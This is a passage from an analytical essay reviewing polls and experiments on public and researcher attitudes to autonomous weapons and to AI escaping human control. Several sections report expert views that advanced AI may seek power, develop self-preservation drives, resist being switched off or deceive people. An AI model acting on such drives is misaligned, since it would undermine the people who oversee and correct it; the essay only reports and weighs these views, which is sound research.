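| Machines should not be allowed to kill | 66% | 70% | 66% |
| The weapons would be unaccountable | 54% | 36% | 53% |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 45% | 19% | 42% |
| They would be illegal | 21% | 19% | 24% |

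The most common concern applies even to a weapon that never disobeys or makes a mistake. The worry about accountability is mostly that people might escape blame for what their weapons did. Technical failure is the listed concern closest to loss of control, but it suggests a breakdown more than a machine with its own aims. The list did not include weapons turning on their owners. Someone with that fear could have chosen "something else", as 9 percent did in 2018, or the nearest item on the list. The polls are therefore good evidence that a moral objection is common among opponents, but they don't reliably measure how many opponents fear runaway AI.

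### Answers in people's own words

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked people to explain their views in their own words. YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults for her in May 2013, weeks after the campaign's launch. According to her university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 39 percent strongly.

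Some opponents feared the machine, mentioning malfunctions, machines' lack of a conscience, the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters, and the loss of human control over machines with the power to kill. Others feared its user, mentioning dictators who might use the weapons to violate human rights more efficiently. The press release does not give the number in each group, but Carpenter later wrote that opponents tended to cite moral and ethical principles, alongside some "pragmatic dystopian fears". Most supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces.

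Carpenter also tested the complaint that campaigners were frightening people with the term "killer robots". She randomly varied whether respondents read that phrase or "fully autonomous weapons", and the wording made no significant difference. If opposition came mainly from images of murderous robots, the term "killer robots" should have increased it.

*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that people with military connections were more opposed to these weapons than the general public. Opposition was 63 percent among veterans, 62 percent among those with family in the military and 73 percent among active-duty troops, although an ordinary sample of 1,000 adults contains only a handful of active-duty troops. These groups know more about real weapons than most people do, which makes it harder to dismiss opposition as a product of films.

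### The dispute over what the polls measure

Campaigners had a legal reason to care about these numbers. Under the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, the "dictates of public conscience" apply where no specific rule does. If most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, campaigners can cite the clause as an existing legal objection to those weapons.

Michael Horowitz, who later joined the Pentagon, thought it too early to make that claim. In his 2016 experiment, 48 percent of the Americans asked about autonomous weapons without any context opposed them, and 38 percent supported them. Support was higher among participants who read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they would work better than the alternatives, or that rivals were developing them. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on the context.

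In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that the experiment's scenarios described the weapons' possible advantages but none of their dangers. Her own respondents had worried about civilian deaths, robots "going haywire" and a greater likelihood of war. She compared the method to asking people about torture after telling them that it works.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He wrote that Carpenter had already established that most people were opposed, so he wanted to know how firm their opposition was. He also strongly suspected that describing the weapons as worse than the alternatives would increase opposition.

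Despite their disagreement, Carpenter and Horowitz both found that opponents outnumber supporters when people get no context, and both accepted that context changes the answers. But Horowitz left out the scenario that matters most here, as Carpenter noted. If he had told some people that the weapons might turn on their operators, and others that the weapons might kill civilians by mistake, he could have compared the two fears directly.

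Horowitz noted that in any of these polls, people who dislike all weapons will say they dislike autonomous ones too. Their answers don't reflect a fear of AI or an objection to machines that kill.

### Films about armed machines

Kevin Young and Carpenter found in a survey experiment that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons (*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, 2018).

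Films may have caused some of that opposition, but people choose what they watch, and those who already find armed machines disturbing may be drawn to films about them. The link also doesn't show what viewers took from the films, since someone who watched *The Terminator* could come away distrusting armies, AI or mechanical killing. A better test would be to show *The Terminator* to one randomly chosen group and *Slaughterbots*, in which the drones obey their users, to another. If only *The Terminator* increased opposition, the machines' rebellion would be the likely reason.

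### When the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes

A later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023), tested how much opposition to autonomous weapons depends on expecting them to hit the wrong people. In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone with a remote human pilot or one whose computer program would choose the target. Respondents had to say which of the two armed drones the commander should use, even if they disliked all weapons.

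The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group received no information about which drone was more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and only 7 percent of that group chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read that, in earlier operations, the risk of this mistake had been the same for both drones or higher for the piloted one.

Rosendorf and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share of people who chose it divided by the share who did not, so if 7 percent chose it, the odds are 7 ÷ 93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 0.15, which means 13 percent chose it. The other percentages in the table are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way and are approximate.

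| Risk of hitting civilians, as described to the group | Odds compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times (may be chance) | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to turn overwhelming rejection into majority support. Rosendorf and colleagues also asked 300 other Americans, who were given no information about risk, to estimate the chance of misidentification. These respondents put it at 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Many people evidently reject the autonomous drone partly because they expect it to make more mistakes.

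Most people in the group without risk information who chose the piloted drone said that a person would be better at telling insurgents from villagers, or that they doubted AI was advanced enough. One participant thought a human pilot made it "less likely for the drone to perform unexpected actions", which could mean anything from a software fault to a rebellion. The concern here is loss of control through error, as in the Patriot shootings, and most people can worry about that without a theory of runaway AI.

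Accountability mattered less than the Ipsos polls might suggest. The fifth group was told that the risk was equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but it was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than the group told only that the risk was equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were neither more nor less likely than other respondents to choose it.

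The moral objection was also weaker than a list of objections would suggest. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those more concerned about human dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many had still chosen it when the piloted drone was even modestly more dangerous to civilians. In the separate survey, 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill than for a human pilot to do so, while 71 percent saw no difference in how undignified the death would be.

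These results seem to contradict the 2018 Ipsos survey, in which 70 percent of American opponents chose the moral objection and only 19 percent chose technical failures. The wording may explain part of the difference, since many people would not use "technical failure" to describe a drone's bad judgment, such as mistaking a farmer for a fighter. People may also believe that machines should not kill and still prefer the machine that kills fewer civilians. The survey only asked them to choose from a list of reasons, while the experiment made them weigh the moral objection against lives.

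About a third of participants still preferred the piloted drone after reading that it was much more likely to hit civilians. Some probably object to killing by machine on principle, others may not have believed the figures, and a few may fear that the machines will turn on people, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons. Its participants came from an online platform and were not fully representative of Americans. The scenario involved a single strike on insurgents, which gave the machine little opportunity to do anything else.

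### AI agents or the people who use AI

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose AI agents. The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which, if they had any effect, probably raised the share who chose the agents.

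In this poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, and at least 40 percent of all respondents must therefore have had this concern without putting AI agents first. Some of them may have feared both dangers and found misuse slightly worse. Others may have pictured people using AI to kill on a vast scale, since the survival question, like Zhang and Dafoe's in 2018, did not specify a cause.

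CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from the same month, in which respondents could express both worries. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use the models to harm others. The 33 percent in Quinnipiac's poll therefore understates how many Americans fear AI acting on its own, because it counts only those for whom that is the greater worry.

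Neither poll mentioned weapons, and people who use AI to cause harm could be criminals, terrorists or governments. Other polls asked specifically about the military. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 48 percent said that AI should never pick military targets, 24 percent were open to it and 28 percent were unsure, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. By then, news reports had revealed that the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

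Neither question specified whether a person would approve the targets. Respondents could have had in mind a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon or both.

Differences between the parties give a clue to what people were judging. A second poll from early 2026, for the technology think tank ITIF (2026), asked how concerned people were about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. The table compares the answers with responses to Politico's September question about AI destroying humanity.

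| Answer, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets (Quinnipiac) | 72% | 27% | 45 points |
| Very concerned about weapons that select and fire on their own (ITIF) | 63% | 49% | 14 points |
| Very concerned about errors by military AI with no human to intervene (ITIF) | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| AI is at least a moderate risk to humanity (Politico; Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

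The wide gap between the parties on target selection suggests that many people were judging the user, a military under a Republican president that was already using AI this way. The parties differ much less on the questions about machines acting without people. In 2013, under a Democratic president, Carpenter found opposition to autonomous weapons across the political spectrum. These comparisons are rough, because the polls use different scales and "very concerned" is a stronger answer than "oppose". But distrust of the current government seems to explain opinion about AI targeting much better than it explains opinion about fully autonomous weapons.

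Opposition to fully autonomous weapons remains widespread. In ITIF's poll, only 21 percent supported developing and deploying them. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for an advocacy group in March, 75 percent of 2,200 adults agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. On the next question, 57 percent disagreed that AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, and 29 percent agreed. Some people who want human judgment as a rule apparently allow for exceptions.

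### Both fears in the same people

To find out whether the people who fear runaway AI are the ones who oppose autonomous weapons, researchers have to ask the same people about both rather than compare separate polls. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people early in 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and China.

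Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain.

| Average answer (1–7) | Britain | United States | China |
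|---|---|---|---|
| The autonomous defence system is appropriate | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |
| Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.05 | 5.49 |
| Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity | 5.60 | 5.59 | 4.89 |

Respondents agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions, but many of them then found a machine that does so fairly appropriate. The word "defence" probably made the machine seem more acceptable, and respondents may have taken "enemy units" to mean tanks more than people. The same respondents also tended to agree that AI could threaten humanity, so a person can have that fear and still accept an autonomous weapon.

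Jungherr and colleagues then compared people who were alike in age, sex, education and the other attitudes measured. Those whose moral opposition to autonomous weapons was one standard deviation, or a typical distance, above average rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower. Those whose perception of AI's risks was equally far above average rated it 0.19 points higher. Belief in AI's benefits raised the rating far more, by 0.74 points.

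The people who saw the greatest risks in AI did not give these weapons the lowest ratings, which they should have done if opposition to the weapons mainly expressed a fear of AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI and therefore think their own country needs it before its enemies use it. Others may regard AI as powerful, able to do both good and harm.

This result is uncertain for three reasons. The measure of risk combines worries about lost jobs, manipulated voters, people losing control over their lives and threats to humanity's existence, and the first two are not about AI escaping human control. Some people also tend to give high numbers whatever the question, which would make fear of AI and approval of weapons appear to go together. And if fear of AI leads people to adopt the moral objection, comparing people with equally strong moral objections hides part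 of that fear's effect. The researchers could test the link more directly by reporting how answers about threats to humanity alone relate to ratings of the autonomous system.

Present evidence suggests that the two fears overlap only partly. Many people hold both, but most opposition to autonomous weapons would probably remain if nobody feared runaway AI, because opponents also have moral objections, worry about mistakes and distrust governments. It is not yet known how many people oppose these weapons mainly because they fear machines escaping control.

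Researchers could largely settle this by also asking opponents whether they would still object if the weapon were certain to obey its operators. Those who changed their minds would have feared loss of control. Researchers would have to state that the weapon made no more mistakes than a soldier, since an obedient drone can still misidentify its target. They could instead tell a second, randomly chosen group that only a government they trusted could ever use the weapon, and see whether more people changed their minds. Asking everyone beforehand how likely they thought runaway AI was would show whether the people reassured by obedience were the ones who feared runaway AI.

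## How far AI researchers share these fears

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for the work on neural networks that led to modern deep learning. When they won it in March 2019, Hinton and Bengio used the publicity to warn about autonomous weapons, and LeCun had also signed a letter against them. None of the three was then campaigning against the risk of AI escaping human control. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio feared this, but LeCun still did not. Surveys of other AI researchers likewise show wide opposition to building autonomous weapons and deep disagreement about whether AI might escape control.

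### The three Turing Award winners

According to iNFOnews, Hinton said that the technology to build autonomous weapons already existed, so they were not a worry about the distant future. He compared them with landmines, which he called "very stupid" but lethal and autonomous, so his fear did not depend on machines being intelligent. Bengio pointed out that with facial recognition "you could basically select a particular list of people and have them killed". He wanted a treaty even if the great powers stayed out. The United States, China and Russia had all refused to join the ban on landmines, but American companies had gradually stopped making mines because of the stigma.

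Bengio was also worried about the people who would control AI. According to Common Dreams, he told the journal *Nature* that the most concerning work was happening out of sight, in military labs, security organisations and companies that serve governments or the police. He did not trust any of them to regulate themselves.

In the same week, the New York Times profile *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (29 March 2019) quoted Bengio dismissing the "Terminator scenario" as "ridiculous". He said that machines have no egos and are not slaves longing for freedom, and that people imagine a revolt because they project their own psychology onto machines. LeCun and Zador published much the same argument six months later. It is a good answer to the fear of a resentful machine, but it doesn't address Omohundro's chess robot, which resents nobody. So Bengio could keep believing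 that machines lack human feelings and still come to fear them.

He also thought there was plenty of time. "It might take a very long time before we reach human-level AI," he said in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile of the three winners in Communications of the ACM. In the same article, LeCun said the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had expected machines more intelligent than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. Language models had surprised him by doing things that seemed to require understanding, such as explaining why a joke is funny. He had also concluded that digital machines can learn in a way that brains cannot. Thousands of copies of one model can each train on different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so each copy gains what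 the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. Hinton argued that a machine that overtook people would find that more control helped with almost any goal, which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Bengio changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the middle of 2023 he thought human-level AI might be only five to twenty years away. Nobody knew how to make such a machine reliably do what its makers intended, and he doubted that competing companies and states would wait until somebody did. One reason he gave for not having worried sooner was that researchers find it hard to accept that work they are proud of could be dangerous.

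In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the three as the most cited AI researchers in history. Yann LeCun, who thought chatbots had brought dangerous machines hardly any closer, did not sign.

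Hinton has grown more worried since. In an interview for his 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, he named cyber attacks, engineered pandemics and loss of control over beings more intelligent than humans as risks. In December 2025 he told CNN that AI had improved faster than he had expected, particularly at reasoning and deceiving people. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and he chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. LeCun still expects machines to match people eventually, though not through language models. All three now accept that such machines are possible, but they disagree about how close today's methods have come and how far people can trust engineers to keep the machines under control.

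### The protest against Project Maven

A year before the award, some people who build AI had acted on their objections to military work. In early 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, in which software picked out people and vehicles in drone footage. That April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

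Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. If so, Maven was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The protesters objected to helping an army find people to kill, and nobody suggested that Maven might escape control. The protesters had some reason to doubt that the software would stay in its original role, since iNFOnews reported that the eventual aim was to load it onto the drones.

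In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. Google dropped that ban in 2025. A year later, only about a fifth as many people signed the letter opposing the Gemini deal as had signed the Maven letter.

The 3,000 signers were less than 4 percent of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company, and many were not AI researchers, so the letter is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thought. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) is a better source. It reports an autumn 2019 survey of researchers' views on Google's decision. Fifty-nine percent supported the decision, including 38 percent who supported it strongly, and 9 percent opposed it. Most of the rest were neutral.

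### What researchers would refuse to build

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent considered two of three military uses of AI and said whether researchers in their own country should work on them. Those who opposed a use then said what they would do if their own organisation took it up.

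| Share of everyone asked about each use | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance for intelligence agencies | Military logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose researchers working on it | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Would avoid the project themselves | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Would sign a petition against it | 45% | 25% | 8% |
| Would resign or threaten to | 31% | 11% | 3% |

Most of these researchers rejected weapons that choose their own targets, but they did not oppose all military work. On average they slightly favoured work on logistics, which also helps an army fight.

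The last row probably overstates how many people would resign, because threatening to resign in a survey has no consequences. Maven resembled the surveillance work more than the weapons work, so the closest figure is 11 percent. If that share of Google's 3,000 signers had resigned, about 330 people would have left, but about a dozen did. The comparison is rough because 80 percent of the survey's respondents worked in academia and would seldom face such a choice.

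People in industry may also be more willing to work with the military. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed AI professionals in American companies. Their title contrasts two reactions to Pentagon work, "cool projects" and "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine". Most felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects, and they were keener if the work had humanitarian uses. Zhang and colleagues note that they were more opposed to battlefield applications than to others. In both surveys, objections grew as the work got closer to killing.

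Distrust of the military seems to be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust"). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73. The American public had given it 1.56 in 2018, among their highest ratings for any institution. Only 56 researchers rated the US military, so their average is imprecise, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with an average of 1.74 compared with 1.06.

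Sixty-eight percent of the researchers also wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but they did not necessarily all fear runaway AI. Zhang and colleagues described safety research as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher who only wanted driverless cars to cope with snow could have supported giving it a higher priority.

### The 5 percent chance

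Katja Grace has led the longest-running surveys of what AI researchers expect from advanced AI. In each round, she and her colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table gives the results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) and from the 2019 survey by Zhang's team, which asked the same question.

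| Year | People who took part | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| 2019 (Zhang's team) | 524 | 17% | 2% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

Grace ran another round in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results, so the newest figures in this series are three years old.

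The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16 percent. If the highest answer were 94 percent instead, the mean would rise to 22 percent and the median would not change. A mean well above the median is therefore a sign that a minority gave very high answers.

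AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to lead to an extremely bad outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. This made 5 percent sound like an agreed estimate. Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 38 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, while 42 percent gave it less than 5 percent. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more.

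Between 2016 and 2023, the median chance AI researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 percent. The median for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5 percent, even though the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49 to 70 percent.

### Extinction by what means

Like the similar answer in the 2018 public survey, "extremely bad" does not specify a cause. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

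| Cause in the question | People asked | Median | Gave about 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second question is the closest that any large survey of researchers has come to asking about runaway AI. Its median answer was twice as high as the first question's, which is inconsistent. A disaster caused by people's inability to control an advanced AI is also a disaster caused by an AI advance, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that the estimates depend partly on how the question is worded.

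Other answers from 2023 suggest a weaker fear of runaway AI. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, and the median researcher thought only one, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not. They also listed eleven worrying scenarios, which did not include autonomous weapons. Eighty-six percent of researchers thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Seventy-three percent said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, and 73 percent about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked only seventh for extreme concern.

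Researchers seem to have rejected the popular picture of the danger from AI more than the danger itself. Fifty-five percent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. But 54 percent thought that Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced machine gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", was at least a very important problem.

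### Who answers, and how the question is put

About 85 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 did not take part. This would skew the results only if those who replied held different views from those who did not, for example if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Suppose that one researcher in ten puts the risk at 50 percent, the rest put it at 5 percent, and the worried ones are twice as likely to reply. They would then make up 18 percent of the replies instead of 10 percent. The mean estimate would rise from 9.5 to about 13 percent, but the median would stay at 5 percent.

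Grace answers this objection at length in the *FAQ* of her research group, AI Impacts. The invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people, who are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm. Grace has an interest in defending her own work, and two of its funders also fund research on AI risk, but this result makes it hard to attribute the median to people who took part because they were already worried.

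A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending a talk at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of the first extinction question before the talk began. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. The later date and some changes to the question may explain part of the difference, but people who go to a talk about extinction are likely to be worried about it already.

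The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than the choice of respondents. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of the risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The low estimates came from people who had first read the odds of other rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the others. If 5 percent were just a careless way of saying "almost never", their estimates would probably have been lower.

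In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5 percent said in more than 25 years or never. The headline on his article said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, although he had not asked them whether it would be dangerous.

Knowing how to build AI also does not make someone good at predicting it. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI had solved several such problems by the end of 2026. The researchers had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, at least in mathematics, and their estimates of risk rested partly on those forecasts. A new survey might produce higher estimates of risk, though faster progress could also have persuaded some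 researchers that AI is easier to control than they had feared.

The newest large survey of experts covers a broader range of AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The five they judged most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyber attacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if business continued as usual.

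This result is less alarming than it sounds beside Grace's 5 percent, because a catastrophe here could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A bad enough cyber attack could cause a loss that large without killing anyone. The weapons category also covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it does not show how the experts regard autonomous ones.

### Tools and agents

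Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability, known in slang as "P(doom)", at 99 percent, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. To find out why experts differ, Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking how far they agreed with common arguments about risk. About two-thirds were academics, and the rest worked mainly in industry or on AI safety.

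Field found that people who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He calls this the "controllable tool" view. Other people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophes. He calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view.

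| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers' average (1–5) | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
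| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters are sets of beliefs more than two opposing camps of people. Since 77 percent agreed with the last statement and 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it. Academics and people in industry expected self-preservation drives almost as strongly as safety researchers did, but differed from them far more over the off switch.

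Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising machines more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

His evidence for this explanation is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, so the fear may come before the knowledge. Field partly tested this by giving each person a short text. Some read Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and others read a news article that did not mention extinction. None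 of the texts clearly changed people's minds. A few pages may be too little to undo years of professional experience, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's summary should have had some effect.

The sample was also small, since only about 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. Fewer than a dozen were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study.

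Two experts, like the 2015 campaigners, were more afraid of the people in charge of AI than of AI itself. Asked about the greatest misconception in the debate, one wrote that catastrophic risk comes less from rogue AI than from slow harm to society, such as autonomous weapons leading to more military confrontation. The other thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI.

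### Researchers and the public, fear by fear

Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers about nearly the same list of 13 problems that Zhang and Dafoe had shown the American public a year earlier. Both groups rated how important it was for governments and companies to manage each problem, from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important").

| Problem | AI researchers, 2019 | American public, 2018 |
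|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| AI-assisted surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Risks from competition between the United States and China | 1.77 | 2.52 |

Researchers and the public differed so little on autonomous weapons that the difference could be due to chance. This is compatible with many researchers' refusal to work on these weapons, because the question was about treaties to prevent their misuse, and a person can refuse to build something without expecting much from a treaty. The public could also support treaties while trusting its own army.

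Researchers ranked accidents in critical systems among their top three problems, while the public ranked them near the bottom, probably because the two groups were given different wording. The public's version described failures that could kill a tenth of humanity, while the researchers' version gave as examples a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash. Both groups may therefore have judged the likelihood sensibly, despite their different rankings.

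The largest gap was over competition with China, which bears on the fear of an arms race and a flash war. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Europe rated it lowest, at 1.59, and those who had done so in China gave it 2.26. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many researchers thought the risks were real but doubted that governments and companies could reduce them by "carefully managing" the rivalry. Nearly half of the researchers worked outside North America, so they had less reason than the American public to see China as a rival.

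Value alignment is the item closest to runaway AI, and researchers cared about it less than the public did. They also expected better results from high-level machine intelligence. In the 2019 survey, the median researcher gave good outcomes a much higher chance than bad ones, while in 2018 more Americans expected a bad outcome than a good one. The 12 percent of Americans who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" are not comparable to the researchers' median of 2 or 5 percent, because the American figure is a share of people and the researchers' figure is a probability.

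Later studies have found the same difference in outlook, though they say less about each separate fear. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters rated large-scale risks from AI as both more likely and more damaging than AI experts did. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed the public and AI experts in 2024, with 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts taking part, according to eWeek. Fifty-one percent of the public but only 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

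These were general questions, and someone who is excited about AI in medicine may still dread it in weapons. The experts had also built careers on AI, which may make them better informed but gives them reasons to think well of it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, object that Pew covered only Americans and drew its public sample from a standing panel. Their own survey was more international, but it recruited just 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public through mailing lists, social media and Reddit, so it is a weaker guide to what either group thinks.

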